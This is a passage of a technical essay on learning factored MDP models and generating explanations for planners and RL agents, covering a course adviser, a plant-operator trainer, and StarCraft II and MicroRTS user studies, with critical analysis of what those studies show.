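|---|---|---|---|
| States | 500 | 7,200 | 14.4 times |
| Steps for factored Rmax, with the graph supplied | 1,676 | 19,866 | 11.85 times |
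| Steps for DOORMAX | 529 | 821 | 1.55 times |

For factored Rmax, the tables for the four moves grow from 60 entries to 220, less than fourfold, while the number of steps grows almost twelvefold. The larger tables therefore account for only part of the increase in steps. The agent also has to drive to each place where an entry is missing, and those trips are longer on a larger grid.

The comparison partly reflects the different help people gave each agent. They gave factored Rmax its dependency arrows and some convenient variables, and they gave DOORMAX the relation "touching a wall", which already contains most of what there is to learn about moving. Agents that see only images must find such variables themselves. In the video game *Pitfall!*, a hand-built program recognised the objects on the screen, and DOORMAX then learned to cross the first screen after 494 actions. Under one of its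 learned rules, walking right has no effect when a wall is to the right. Anyone can check that rule. However, DOORMAX works only where actions have deterministic results, and Diuk and colleagues had no provably efficient version for worlds where results depend on chance.

### How much experience is behind a number

Suppose the taxi's engine sometimes stalls, so a move can fail even when nothing is in the way, and a learned table gives moving north a 0.8 probability of success. If that estimate comes from eight successes in ten tries, its 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) is about 0.49 to 0.94. With 800 successes in 1,000 tries, the interval narrows to about 0.77 to 0.82. The difference matters more in longer forecasts. The table gives a 0.41 probability that four moves in a row all succeed, but the interval for that probability is about 0.06 to 0.78 after ten tries and 0.35 to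 0.45 after 1,000.

An inspector therefore needs to see the count beside each number. Even then, about five intervals in a table of 100 entries will miss the true value.

Arrows can be uncertain too, but a single printed graph doesn't show this because it either includes an arrow or omits it. Suppose an empty taxi succeeds in eight of ten moves north, and a taxi with a passenger in only three of ten. If we initially treat all success rates as equally likely and give an arrow from "passenger aboard" a probability of 0.5, Bayes' rule raises that probability to 0.84. Many learners favour small graphs, so they give each arrow a lower initial probability. If it is 0.1, the same data raise it to only 0.37.

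The agent in *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains* (Ross and Pineau, 2008) keeps eight or ten sampled graphs, each with its own counts, and reweights them after every step by how well they predicted what happened. When all of them predict badly, it draws new ones. When planning, it accounts for the remaining uncertainty by looking a few steps ahead across the whole set. The share of the weight on graphs that contain a given arrow gives a probability for that arrow, but only a rough one, because there are so few graphs.

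They tried this on networks of computers whose connections the agent didn't know. On a line of ten computers, the agent reached the best possible return within about 200 steps, as fast as an agent that knew the connections. An agent that assumed every variable depended on every other took much longer, and on a tree of thirteen computers it had not improved after 1,500 steps.

The third network was dense, with two groups of six computers, each connected to all the others in its group. The agent that learned its graph predicted this network better than the agent that knew the correct one, even though the learned graphs were still far from correct. With six or more parents per computer, the correct graph needs tables of at least 64 entries each, and the agent that knew this graph could not fill them quickly. With too few arrows, the tables are smaller, so an agent can make roughly right predictions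 much sooner. Accurate predictions therefore don't show that the arrows are correct, and a graph with few arrows may reflect a lack of data more than a simple world.

A planner can also use the intervals directly. A robust MDP allows each probability to lie anywhere within a range, and its optimal policy is the one with the best worst-case result. Suppose the taxi can reach its passenger by four moves across a car park or five along a road. It has made ten tries in the car park and 1,000 on the road, and 80% have succeeded in each place.

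| Success probability used | Expected steps, car park | Expected steps, road |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate, 0.8 for both | 5.0 | 6.25 |
| Bottom of the interval | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| Top of the interval | 4.3 | 6.1 |

A planner that uses the estimates crosses the car park. An optimistic planner does too, and will learn more about the car park on the way. A robust planner takes the road. The two estimates of 0.8 don't explain that choice, but the intervals do. In a factored model, each table entry can have its own interval, so a person has few intervals to read. However, finding the worst case is harder because the probability of a next state is a product of several uncertain terms.

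### An arrow that reflects a habit

More data don't always correct a wrong arrow, because the agent's behavior determines which data it sees. Suppose again that the taxi never stalls, and that every passenger so far has waited in the top row and travelled to the bottom. The taxi drives north only when empty, except for some attempts just after a pickup, when it is in the top row and can't go any further. Its record has 80 successful moves north, all with an empty taxi, and 20 failures, all with a passenger aboard.

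In this record, "passenger aboard" and the taxi's row both predict failure perfectly, but splitting on the passenger takes two branches and splitting on the row takes five. If the tree only has to predict whether the taxi moves, each branch lowers Jonsson and Barto's score by about 4.6 points with the standard penalty. The passenger split scores −9.2 and the row split −23.0, so the algorithm picks the passenger. The resulting model is small and readable, but it is wrong. A reader might still find it plausible, perhaps by assuming that the taxi is too weak to carry a passenger uphill.

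The error can also persist because the model predicts that the taxi can't take a passenger from the bottom to the top, so the planner has no reason to try. Driving an empty taxi to the top row and moving north would test this directly. Four failures there would be enough to make the row score better than the passenger.

DOORMAX's partly learned rule has a similar fault. After the two moves east, the pattern 100\*001 still requires a wall to the north and a passenger aboard, only because both were present each time. The algorithm treats other states as unknown, so it will test them, but a person reading the rule at this stage could mistake these conditions for causes.

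Jonsson and Barto point out that a robot can't set a variable to a chosen value and watch what follows, as learners in many other settings can, because it has to reach each situation by acting. Their agent therefore prefers actions that even out its data across the values of each variable. This helped in the coffee and taxi tasks, but random actions did better in the factory task. Jonsson and Barto attribute that result to the method's use of local information, which can keep the agent balancing its data in one region without visiting others.

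### A variable the agent doesn't have

A model can also learn a probability of 0.8 in a deterministic world. In the original taxi task, moving north fails in the five cells of the top row and works in the other twenty. If the taxi visits all cells equally often, a model that leaves out the taxi's row will learn that moving north succeeds with probability 0.8. More experience only narrows the interval around 0.8, although the true probability is 0 in the top row and 1 everywhere else.

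The order of the failures can expose the mistake. If the engine stalled at random, a move right after a failure would succeed 80% of the time. With the row missing, that move always fails because the taxi is still against the wall. An inspector can find this pattern in the sequence of events but not in the table of totals.

*Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) presents an agent that can ask for the variables it lacks. An expert who knows the true model watches the agent and occasionally names an action that would have been better in the last step, if the agent has been doing badly enough and some time has passed since the previous advice. The expert doesn't describe the state, since that could require listing many variables missing from the agent's model.

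Advice that seems contradictory can reveal a variable the agent is missing. Suppose the expert once recommends moving north and later, in a state that looks identical to the agent, recommends dropping the passenger off. Both pieces of advice are true, so the two states must differ in some way the agent can't see. The agent asks which variable differs, and the expert names one. The agent asks a similar question when states that look the same give different rewards. Rewards in this setting are never random, so the difference proves that a variable is missing. Different next states don't prove this, because transitions may be random.

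The agent can't look up the past values of a new variable, so its old counts no longer fit the larger model. Innes and Lascarides discard the counts but use what the agent had concluded from them as a starting point for the new tables. They also assign a small initial probability to graphs that include the new variable.

One test used the coffee robot, which started with one variable, "the user has coffee", and one action, moving. Over 1,000 steps, averaged across 50 runs, the agent discovered what it needed and settled on the best policy. An agent that forgot everything at each discovery also reached the best policy, but more slowly. The results were similar in a factory task with 14 variables, 14 actions and 774,144 state-action pairs, where the agent's initial model included only the goal of connecting two parts.

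On the coffee task, a more tolerant expert let the agent carry on once its policy was good enough and never mentioned the action of fetching the umbrella, which would have raised the reward only slightly. The proof that the agent ends up close to the best policy assumes that every missing variable affects which action is best in some state, and that the expert knows the whole true model and never makes a mistake.

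## A course adviser: explaining recommendations from a factored model

The tables of a factored model show what an action does at the next step. People who get advice from a planner usually want to know why it chose one action over another, and the reason may lie many steps ahead. *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2009) presents a way to generate such explanations automatically. Its main example is a program that recommends courses to computer science students at the University of Waterloo.

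In the program's model, a student takes two elective courses in each of the last three terms. There are seven electives, so there are 21 possible pairs. Each course has a variable for its grade, which is good, pass, fail or not taken. Other variables hold the student's average so far (good or pass), the number of courses completed, the subject areas covered and the term. The grade in a new course depends on the student's average and on the grades in that course's prerequisites, with probabilities taken from the records of 14,000 students. The student can earn one reward for passing six electives and another for covering three areas, both only at the end of the third term. The model has 117.4 million states.

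Khan, Poupart and Black (2008) point out in *Explaining Recommendations Generated by MDPs* that a student who has to pass six electives in three terms can never complete the course requirement after failing one. After a failure, the program plans only for the areas, which few students would guess from a list of recommended courses.

### Counting visits to rewarding states

The method rests on a quantity called the discounted occupancy frequency. This is the expected number of times an agent visits a state s' if it starts in s_0 and follows policy π, with later visits discounted by γ in the same way as later rewards. It satisfies

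λ(s') = [1 if s' = s_0, otherwise 0] + γ · Σ over s of P(s'|s,π(s)) · λ(s).

The bracket counts the starting state, and the sum adds the discounted visits that arrive from other states. The value of the policy is then each state's frequency times its reward:

V(s_0) = Σ over s of λ(s) · R(s).

This gives the same number as the usual step-by-step calculation but groups the value by outcome instead of by time. When the reward is a sum of separate parts, states that have the same reward for one part can share a single frequency for that part. With the coffee robot's two rewards, the value is 0.8 · λ(user has coffee) + 0.2 · λ(dry).

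Take again the rainy day on which the robot should fetch the umbrella before it sets off. With a discount factor of 0.95, something that is true at every step from now on has a frequency of 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. These are the frequencies for three possible first actions, if the robot acts optimally afterwards:

| First action | User has coffee | Robot is dry | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the umbrella | 14.57 | 20 | 15.66 |
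| Try to deliver coffee it doesn't have | 13.84 | 20 | 15.07 |
| Set off for the shop | 15.41 | 1.5 | 12.63 |

The pointless delivery only wastes a step. Setting off at once gets the coffee sooner, but the robot is soon wet for good.

### The fewest terms that prove a choice

In their 2008 version, Khan and colleagues only reported a rewarding outcome that the recommended action was likely to reach. In the table, setting off for the shop is the worst of the three choices, but it has the highest coffee frequency, so a program could defend it in the same words.

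The 2009 method asks for a proof. Each frequency multiplied by its reward is a term, and an explanation states some terms and leaves out the rest. For every omitted term the method assumes the worst, which is that those visits earn only the lowest reward r_min that this part of the reward function can give. The value that an explanation can account for is therefore

V_E = Σ over stated terms of λ_i · r_i + Σ over omitted terms of λ_j · r_min.

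An explanation is sufficient if V_E is higher than the full value of every other action. It is minimal if no smaller set of terms is sufficient. Khan, Poupart and Black describe the search most clearly in *Automated Explanations for MDP Policies*. Stating a term raises V_E by λ · (r − r_min), which they call the term's gain. The program sorts the terms by gain and adds them, starting with the largest, until V_E exceeds the full value of the next-best action.

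For the umbrella, the coffee term has a gain of 11.66 and the dryness term a gain of 4. The coffee term alone doesn't exceed the 15.07 of the pointless delivery, but the two terms together total 15.66, so this explanation needs both.

The worst-case assumption matters when some rewards are negative, because leaving out a penalty would otherwise make an action look better than it is. Under this assumption, adding 10 to every reward or doubling them all doesn't change the best action, and Khan and colleagues prove that it doesn't change the explanation either. A designer debugging the model can therefore take a new explanation as a sign of a more substantive change.

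The program fills in a template to print each term. For one student, the best action is TakeCS343&CS448 because it is likely to lead to six completed courses in the final term "about 0.86 times, which is as high as any other action". The program uses a stronger template only if the frequency is at least twice the next highest, so it would print the same sentence whether the best alternative reached 0.86 or 0.44.

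For the robot, the printed reasons would be that getting the umbrella leads to coffee about 14.57 times and to a dry robot about 20 times, again as high as any other action, since the pointless delivery also keeps the robot dry. They would leave out what happens if the robot sets off at once. The proof works only for someone who also has the rewards and the values of the rival actions, and the templates print neither. Students who tried the system kept asking why one choice was better than another they had in mind. Khan and colleagues then extended it to fill in the same terms for the action the user prefers. For the robot, this would show a dryness figure of 20 for getting the umbrella and 1.5 for setting off at once, which would make the reason for the umbrella obvious.

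### How long the explanations are

Khan and colleagues also applied the method to a system that prompts people with dementia through the steps of washing their hands. The explanations are meant to help caregivers judge whether a prompt makes sense. The original system allowed for uncertainty about what the person was doing, but this version assumes the program can observe the whole state. This version has 207,360 states and three reward variables with 19 values between them. The table below shows how many terms the explanations needed from various starting states. The ratios are the average value of the second-best action divided by that of the best.

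| Terms needed | Course cases | Course ratio | Handwashing cases | Handwashing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 134 | 0.46 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 48 | 0.81 | 142 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0 | – | 94 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0 | – | 119 | 0.68 |
| 5 | – | – | 2 | 0.61 |
| 6 | – | – | 25 | 0.69 |

Explanations mostly get longer as the two best actions get closer in value. The course result is limited evidence that short explanations suffice, because two of the four terms in its reward function are for the lowest reward and so have no gain. No explanation could need more than the other two terms, and 48 of 182 cases needed both. The handwashing result is stronger evidence, because 16 of the 19 terms could have been useful and none of the 382 starting states needed more than six.

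The length of an explanation therefore depends little on how many states or arrows the model has. It is limited by the number of different rewards, which also affects computing time. Once the program had the best policy and the second-best action, it took about one second for the course model and four for the much smaller handwashing model, on a laptop of the time. Khan and colleagues attribute the difference to the course model's simpler rewards.

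Short explanations can still be hard to interpret. In one handwashing example, the program recommends doing nothing because this leads to clean, dry hands about 0.71 times and to a step without a prompt about 12.71 times. These counts are discounted by a factor of 0.95 per step, so one visit that is certain to happen seven steps from now counts as 0.70, almost the same as a 70% chance of a visit right away. A caregiver would need to know which of these the number describes. The course model has no discounting and gives its rewards only once, so 0.86 there is an ordinary probability.

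### Naming one relevant variable

A simpler explanation from the same years names a single variable. In *Integrating Probabilistic and Knowledge-Based Systems for Explanation Generation*, Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues built an assistant for training power-plant operators on a simulator. Four variables describe the part of the plant the trainee controls: the pressure in a water drum, the flow of steam out, the flow of feed water in, and the electricity generated. When a trainee makes a mistake, the assistant gives the correct action and highlights the variable that matters most on a diagram of the plant. For example, it tells the trainee to close the feed-water valve because the plant is generating no electricity.

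An expert wrote the first explanations by hand. To replace the expert, the program takes the current state s, changes one variable X at a time while holding the others fixed, and measures how far the value function moves:

relevance(X) = max V(s') − min V(s'), over the states s' that differ from s at most in X.

If variables tie, the method picks the one whose changes most often alter the best action. In *Policy Explanation in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues (2008) found that the method's choice matched the expert's in all ten cases they compared. They also reported strong agreement on 30 states, and found the value-based rule more specific than the one based on changes of action.

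The coffee robot shows how this can go wrong. In the state where it should fetch the umbrella, giving the user coffee would raise the value by 4.34, making the robot wet would lower it by 3.3, and stopping the rain would raise it by only 0.7. The most relevant variable is therefore whether the user has coffee, so the robot would say it is getting an umbrella because the user has no coffee. That explains the whole errand, but the robot is getting the umbrella because of the rain. The formula measures how much each variable matters in the present state, and the variable that matters most may not be the one that makes one action better than another. Khan objects in a 2013 doctoral thesis that such explanations don't follow the planner's reasoning and may be of little use for debugging, and suggests that a good reason may need several variables together.

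Elizalde and colleagues did test what people learned. They gave one group of trainees explanations and another group only the suggested actions and detected errors, with ten people in all. Everyone then handled similar emergencies without the assistant, and the group that had received explanations did significantly better. But the expert had written those explanations by hand, so the result doesn't show that automatically chosen variables would help as much.

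### What the students' answers measured

Khan and colleagues asked 37 students to judge five recommendations each, three with the program's explanations and two with explanations by human advisers. Across the 111 ratings of the program's explanations, students reported understanding the explanation without any other information in 59% of cases, believed it was accurate in 76%, and found that it added something helpful for the decision in 71%, but they wanted more information in 69%. Students initially disagreed with the recommendation in 26 cases and changed their minds in 9 of them after reading the explanation.

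They also compared the two kinds of explanation:

| | Both together | Adviser's alone | Program's alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most convincing | 57% | 32% | 11% |
| Most trustworthy | 46% | 38% | 16% |
| Easiest to understand | 32% | 65% | 3% |

These figures all record what students believed or preferred, not whether a student could have spotted a mistake in the model. Suppose a student in the last term must pass both recommended courses, and the model gives each a 0.93 chance of a pass. The program reports a 0.86 chance of completing the requirement. If one of the courses has since become harder and only 60% of such students now pass it, the true figure is 0.56, but the program still reports 0.86 and its proof still holds. A student who knew that the course had changed would have trouble objecting, because the explanation combines both courses into one number. The study would have counted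 a student convinced by this explanation among the nine successes.

To find out whether explanations expose errors, the researchers would have had to alter some of the probabilities and see who noticed. Testing understanding would also require questions with right answers, such as what a system will do next. In a later experiment that asked people to predict the actions of an agent playing StarCraft II, those given template explanations did no better than those given none.

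The students' objections show that the explanations were somewhat useful for inspecting the program. Most of those who kept disagreeing wanted it to consider things it left out, such as their interests, their career plans or how hard a course is. When an explanation mentions only degree requirements, readers can tell fairly easily that the program plans for nothing else. The explanations reveal much less about the probabilities. Khan and colleagues acknowledge in the 2011 paper on automated explanations that their method can justify the choice of action given the transition and reward functions, but not the functions themselves.

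A rival course adviser widens the gap between persuading people and informing them. In *A Natural Language Argumentation Interface for Explanation Generation in Markov Decision Processes*, Dodson, Mattei and Goldsmith aim for the most convincing explanation rather than one that accounts for enough reward. Their program replaces probabilities with phrases such as "likely" and names the later courses that the recommended one will prepare the student for. It also cites the grades of past students, which could in principle give the reader evidence from outside the model, but it includes only comparisons in which students like this one did better than average. Dodson and colleagues consider the correctness of the model irrelevant to judging a method of explanation.

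According to Khan's thesis, users in a later comparison accepted these explanations more readily than the templates. The thesis also lists ways to win acceptance by exploiting known biases, such as adding irrelevant details or comparing the choice with extreme alternatives. Higher trust ratings could result from such techniques as easily as from a better understanding of the model.

### How the advisers used the probabilities

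When Khan and colleagues showed the system to undergraduate advisers, the advisers were interested in the transition probabilities themselves, which they thought would help them confirm or correct their impressions of which courses were easy or hard. This is closer to inspecting the model than anything the students did. For a student who hasn't yet taken one course with a single prerequisite, the grade table has eight rows, one for each combination of two possible averages and four possible results in the prerequisite. An adviser who has seen many students take the course can compare each row with that experience. If every variable were a parent, the table would have far too many rows to check this way.

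The only evidence for this is a remark in the advisers' feedback, with no count of how many views they changed or how many of those changes were right. The advisers also proposed using the model to correct their own views, but when they disagree with the model, either could be wrong. A few students asked how much data supported the explanations. That matters here too, because even with 14,000 records, some rows can be based on very few students.

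Even a row with plenty of data could mislead. Students choose their electives, so those who take a hard one may mostly have a talent for the subject, and an average recorded only as "good" or "pass" can't separate them from the rest. The table would then give a high chance of passing, and an adviser who trusted it over a long-held impression that the course is hard might send weaker students into it.

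## A StarCraft II player: testing whether causal graphs help people predict an agent

The students who tried the course adviser only reported what they thought of its explanations. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) tested their explanations by asking 120 people to predict the next actions of an agent that plays StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game in which players gather resources, build bases and send out armies.

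Madumal and colleagues generate their explanations from a causal graph that looks much like the graphs of a factored model. But the agent is model-free, meaning it learned which actions tend to lead to reward without learning to predict their effects on the game. They made the graph for the people who read the explanations, and the agent never uses it.

### Equations with actions attached

In a structural causal model, exogenous variables get their values from outside the model, and every other variable has an equation that computes its value. To find out what would happen if a variable had a different value, we replace its equation with that value and recompute everything that depends on it. This separates causes from signs. A wet coffee robot at the shop is a sign of rain, but pouring water over the robot doesn't change the weather, because the causal arrow runs from rain to wetness.

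A follow-up paper, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), uses the coffee robot as an example. Rain is exogenous because no equation defines it. The user has coffee if the robot has coffee and is in the right place, so those two facts together are the cause. This equation leaves out the delivery action, even though a robot in the office with coffee still has to deliver it. An action influence model includes actions by attaching one to every arrow. Each variable then has a separate equation for each action that affects it, much as a factored MDP has a separate network for each action.

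The StarCraft II agent plays a reduced version of the game with nine variables and four actions: build a supply depot, build barracks, train a marine (a foot soldier), and attack. Barracks train marines, and supply depots raise the number of units a player can support. Madumal and colleagues drew the causal graph by hand. An arrow for building a supply depot runs from the number of workers to the number of depots, and arrows for training a marine run from depots and barracks to the size of the army. The last arrows lead to the numbers of enemy units and enemy buildings destroyed, which bring the reward.

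The program fits the equations while the agent trains. It saves each step of play, and a step in which the agent built a depot updates only the equation for building depots. In the simplest version, every equation is a linear regression. Together, the equations are much less than a transition model, partly because they predict single values instead of probabilities. The equation for army size after training a marine also leaves out the army's previous size, using only depots and barracks as inputs. A dynamic Bayesian network would include an arrow from the old army size to the new one, but this equation gives the same forecast for an army of three as for an army of 22 with the same depots and barracks. Madumal and colleagues wanted the equations to be good enough to support an explanation and did not need them to simulate the game accurately.

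### "Why not build barracks?"

Suppose the agent builds a supply depot and a viewer asks why it didn't build barracks. The agent has 12 workers, one supply depot, two barracks and 22 army units, and it has destroyed 10 enemy units and 7 buildings. The program follows the arrows from supply depots to the army and on to the destroyed units and buildings, then does the same from barracks. It uses the equations to work out a state in which barracks would have been the right choice. That state has three supply depots instead of one and is otherwise the same as the real one. The program puts this difference into a template to produce the explanation that a supply depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more supply depots, and that the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

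The printed answer omits both depot counts, one and three. The goal doesn't explain the choice either, because building barracks serves the same goal. The difference between the counts is the useful part, because a viewer who knew it could check whether the agent builds barracks once it has three depots.

Madumal and colleagues describe three as an optimal value, but it is closer to the number of depots the agent usually had after building one with 12 workers. The equation's only input is the number of workers, and the program fitted it to games the agent played, so the number reflects the agent's habits as well as the rules of the game.

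Those habits help the model predict the agent. To guess the next action, the program compares each variable with the value its equation gives, finds the largest gap, and picks the action attached to that equation. If the agent has one depot and two barracks, and the equations give three depots and two barracks, the program predicts another depot. The method ignores the direction of the gap, so it would also predict another depot if the agent had five.

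The follow-up paper tried a more direct method, a small decision tree trained to imitate the agent's choices. This table gives the share of actions that each method predicted correctly in six tasks:

| Task | Variables | Actions | Linear equations | Small decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 9 | 4 | 94.7% | 97.4% |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 4 | 2 | 83.8% | 96.8% |
| MountainCar (driving up a hill) | 3 | 3 | 69.7% | 88.7% |
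| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 8 | 4 | 68.4% | 72.8% |
| Taxi | 4 | 6 | 68.2% | 82.4% |
| BipedalWalker (a two-legged robot) | 14 | 4 | 56.9% | 68.0% |

BipedalWalker has continuous actions, which the action influence model can't handle accurately. The taxi result is more surprising, because the taxi's world is deterministic and a correct model of it is small. Knowing what each action does evidently isn't enough to predict which one a driver will choose. The StarCraft II accuracy is high, but neither paper compares it with the accuracy of always guessing the agent's most common action, so some of it may come from the agent mostly repeating one action.

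### What 120 people predicted

Madumal and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and divided them evenly into four groups. Everyone watched five 15-second clips of the agent playing. Three groups could ask, as often as they liked, why the agent had or hadn't taken an action. One group saw explanations from the causal graph, with the relevant part of the graph drawn beside the text. Another saw a more detailed graph that included smaller component actions. The third saw explanations based on a template adapted from Khan and colleagues, in which the only reason given was that an action was likely to increase a relevant variable. The fourth group got no explanations.

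Participants then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action in each. A correct prediction scored 2 points, "I don't know" scored 1 and a wrong prediction scored 0, for a maximum of 16.

| Explanation | Mean score | p-value against no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graph | 10.90 | 0.006 |
| Detailed causal graph | 10.20 | 0.097 |
| Relevant-variable template | 8.97 | 0.93 |
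| None | 8.53 | – |

The causal graph also beat the template, with a p-value of 0.034, meaning that a difference at least this large would have a 3.4% probability if the explanations had no effect. The detailed graph didn't differ significantly from any of the other three conditions, so the study can't show whether the extra detail helped or hurt.

Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would score 8, and people without explanations scored barely higher. But few participants can have chosen that answer, because giving it no credit hardly changed the means. Under this stricter scoring, the causal-graph group got about five and a half of the eight predictions right, compared with just over four for the group without explanations. The improvement is real but modest, and its size is uncertain, with a 95% interval for the difference between these groups of about 0.5 to 4.3 points.

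The better group may have learned about the game in general rather than about this agent. The graph contains facts about the game, such as that armies need barracks and depots, and a beginner could use them to predict any sensible player. Participants rated their own StarCraft II experience at about 2 out of 5, so many may have lacked those facts. Comparison with a fifth group that read only a page of rules would have shown how much of the gain came from learning about this agent. Participants who asked more questions did not score significantly higher, although we might have expected them to if each explanation taught them something new.

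The participants' ratings only partly matched their scores. The causal-graph group rated its explanations as significantly more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the template group did, but its ratings for ease of understanding were not significantly higher. Trust in the agent did not differ significantly between groups. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction with the agent before they trust it, or that the agent may not be trustworthy. If it plays badly, better understanding should make people trust it less, so the lack of a significant difference in trust doesn't mean that the explanations failed.

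### A model of the game or of the player

If we edit the equations so that supply depots no longer help the army grow, the program will print different explanations, but the agent will keep building depots exactly as before. The graph fails the edit test that separated the two coffee robots because it was designed to explain the agent's actions, not to choose them. It can pass the checks on meaning and accuracy, but not the check on whether the agent uses it.

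This matters most in unusual situations. The agent may have learned to build a depot whenever it has 12 workers, regardless of how many depots it already has. In ordinary games the numbers of workers and depots rise together, so the explanation and the agent's real rule lead to the same predictions. If the enemy then destroyed two depots while the agent had 15 workers, a viewer who believed the explanation would expect the agent to rebuild them, but the agent would not.

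*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* itself acknowledges that the equations explain why an action would be a good idea, not why the agent chose it. It therefore takes the reasons from the decision tree that imitates the agent. This is closer to the agent's behavior, but a tree that agrees with the agent 97% of the time may still reach its choices in a different way.

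The remedy also keeps the hand-drawn graph as a filter on explanations. In one example, the tree uses army size and the number of barracks to select building a supply depot. The explanation mentions only the army, because barracks aren't on the path of arrows from supply depots to the reward. If the agent's choice depends on how many barracks it has, the filter removes one of the reasons from the explanation.

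The new explanations also name a later action that the present one makes possible. The researchers added this after finding that many of the 240 explanations 30 people wrote about the agent took this form. For instance, one participant wrote that the agent would want barracks so that it could train soldiers. A second neural network predicts the later action.

In a new study, 90 people each took part in three tasks built with StarCraft II, with a different kind of explanation for each. The table shows the share of correct answers:

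| Task | No explanation | Causal graph | Decision tree, graph and later action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack an enemy base | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescue a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Build something jointly with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

The first task repeats the setting of the 2020 experiment, and the causal graph helped about as much as it did then. The evidence for this benefit is borderline. One test gives a p-value of 0.019, but it treats the 120 answers per condition as independent, although 30 people gave four answers each. A t-test on the same comparison gives 0.056. The causal graph made no significant difference in the other two tasks.

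The new explanations beat no explanation in all three tasks but beat the causal graph only in the joint task. There, the researchers asked people what they themselves would do next to help, not what the agent would do. An explanation that names the upcoming action is especially useful for that question, and a correct answer is better evidence that someone understands the task than that they can predict the agent.

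### Explaining the calculation an agent performs

One way to meet the objection is to have the agent choose its actions using a causal model. Part of this already exists. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) describes how *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) extends action influence models to learn the arrows from data and handle continuous actions. Learning the arrows doesn't answer the objection by itself, because an agent can choose actions without using the graph, whether the graph is learned or drawn by hand. If the agent planned with the graph, editing an equation could change what it does.

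In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025) start with agents that already plan, and they build the causal model from the planning calculation. The model's variables include the rewards, the transition probabilities and the values of states, and its equations are the steps that turn these into a choice of action. A separate graph shows how the variables describing the current state determine the action under a fixed policy.

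Roughly, a set of variables causes an action if changing those variables would change the action. We may alter other variables first, as long as altering them alone would not change the action. A cause that needs k other variables altered has a responsibility of 1/(1 + k), so a variable that changes the action by itself has a responsibility of 1.

We can try this on the coffee robot that fetches an umbrella before it sets off in the rain. It is raining, and the robot is dry and has neither an umbrella nor coffee. If it already had coffee, it would deliver it. If any one of the other three facts were different, it would go straight to the shop. Each of the four facts is therefore a cause with a responsibility of 1. Unlike the method of Elizalde and colleagues, which picks out the user's lack of coffee, this one includes the rain. But it doesn't determine which of the four causes to mention.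 MeanRESP, the algorithm that Nashed and colleagues propose, helps to rank causes by averaging over many possible alterations, and they treat the choice of what to tell the user as a separate step.

The same test works on the transition model, where the probability of getting wet is also a cause of fetching the umbrella. An explanation built this way can include only things that the agent's planning uses, so it couldn't include that probability for the robot that plans with the reduced model, which leaves the probability out.

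The exact calculation is possible only for small problems, because the number of alterations to check grows exponentially with the number of variables, so larger problems require random sampling. A model-free network has no explicit rewards or transition probabilities to alter, so the method can change only its inputs. It could show whether the StarCraft II player would still build a supply depot if it already had three, but not what the player expects the depot to achieve.

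Nashed and colleagues showed about 200 people clips of a simulated car and asked them to rank seven explanations of each maneuver by how well they would help someone understand it. People preferred causal explanations to those from earlier methods that used the same type of information. In one case, the earlier method's explanation for a move to the right lane was only that the car was in the left lane. The causal explanation added that the car would have hit something in its lane within two seconds and that the right lane was empty. Participants didn't have to predict what the car would do, and the study didn't compare action influence models, so it doesn't show whether explanations closer to the agent's own calculation help people predict it better.

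### Eight strategy-game players

Zhang and colleagues returned to prediction with CausalXRL, which learns a causal graph from recordings of a trained model-free agent. Their main test uses MicroRTS, a simple research strategy game in which a blue side and a red side build units on a 16 × 16 grid. Experts chose the variables, which are counts such as the number of blue barracks or red heavy units. Because many units act at once, the graph's arrows are no longer labelled with actions.

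For each pair of variables, the program estimates how a change in one would affect the next change in the other, with the remaining variables held fixed. It draws an arrow if at least 97.5% of its estimates have the same sign. A global graph summarizes all the recorded games, and a local causal model shows the arrows and their strengths in one state. In a reduced version of the game, a method based on local models predicted 86.0% of the agent's actions, compared with 80.3% for an ordinary decision tree. The test covered only states in which the graph had an arrow leading to the action.

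The program draws fewer arrows when it is stricter. When Zhang and colleagues required a 95% interval to exclude zero instead of a 90% interval, five arrows disappeared. One ran from blue bases to blue workers and another from red barracks to red heavy units, although bases produce workers and barracks produce heavy units in the game. Perhaps the number of bases rarely changes, so the recordings contain little evidence about its effect. As with the taxi's learned graphs, a missing arrow may only reflect a lack of data.

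Other arrows describe how the players behave rather than the game's rules. In one local model, blue heavy units and blue ranged units each reduce the other's number. The two compete for the same resources, so these arrows mainly reflect how the agent divides its production. Arrows for the red side likewise depend on how the opponent in the recordings plays. The graph uses the same kind of arrow for rules and behavior, so a reader has to know the game to tell them apart.

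For the expert study, the researchers recruited eight people with more than seven years' experience of strategy games. Each expert answered multiple-choice questions about what would happen next under two conditions, with different questions in each. In one condition, they could see the local causal model but not earlier states of the game. In the other, they could see earlier states and SHAP values, which estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output, but not the causal model. The experts gave eight correct answers out of eight with the causal model and four out of eight without it.

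Zhang and colleagues call this result exploratory. Every expert took part in both conditions, so the comparison depends on the four who were wrong without the causal model and right with it. If the conditions were equally easy, four such differences would all favor the same condition about one time in eight. The questions may not have been equally hard, and the causal model was not the only difference between conditions, since experts could look back only in the condition without it.

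The questions also suited the graph. One asked which type of blue unit would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units, and the experts could look for an arrow from red heavy units. In the StarCraft II study, people made predictions about new clips after the explanations had ended, so their scores depended on what they had learned. The MicroRTS experts had the graph in front of them as they answered, so their scores partly measure how well they could read it. Even so, one expert thought the two arrows between heavy and ranged units contradicted each other until the experimenter explained that they represented a trade-off.

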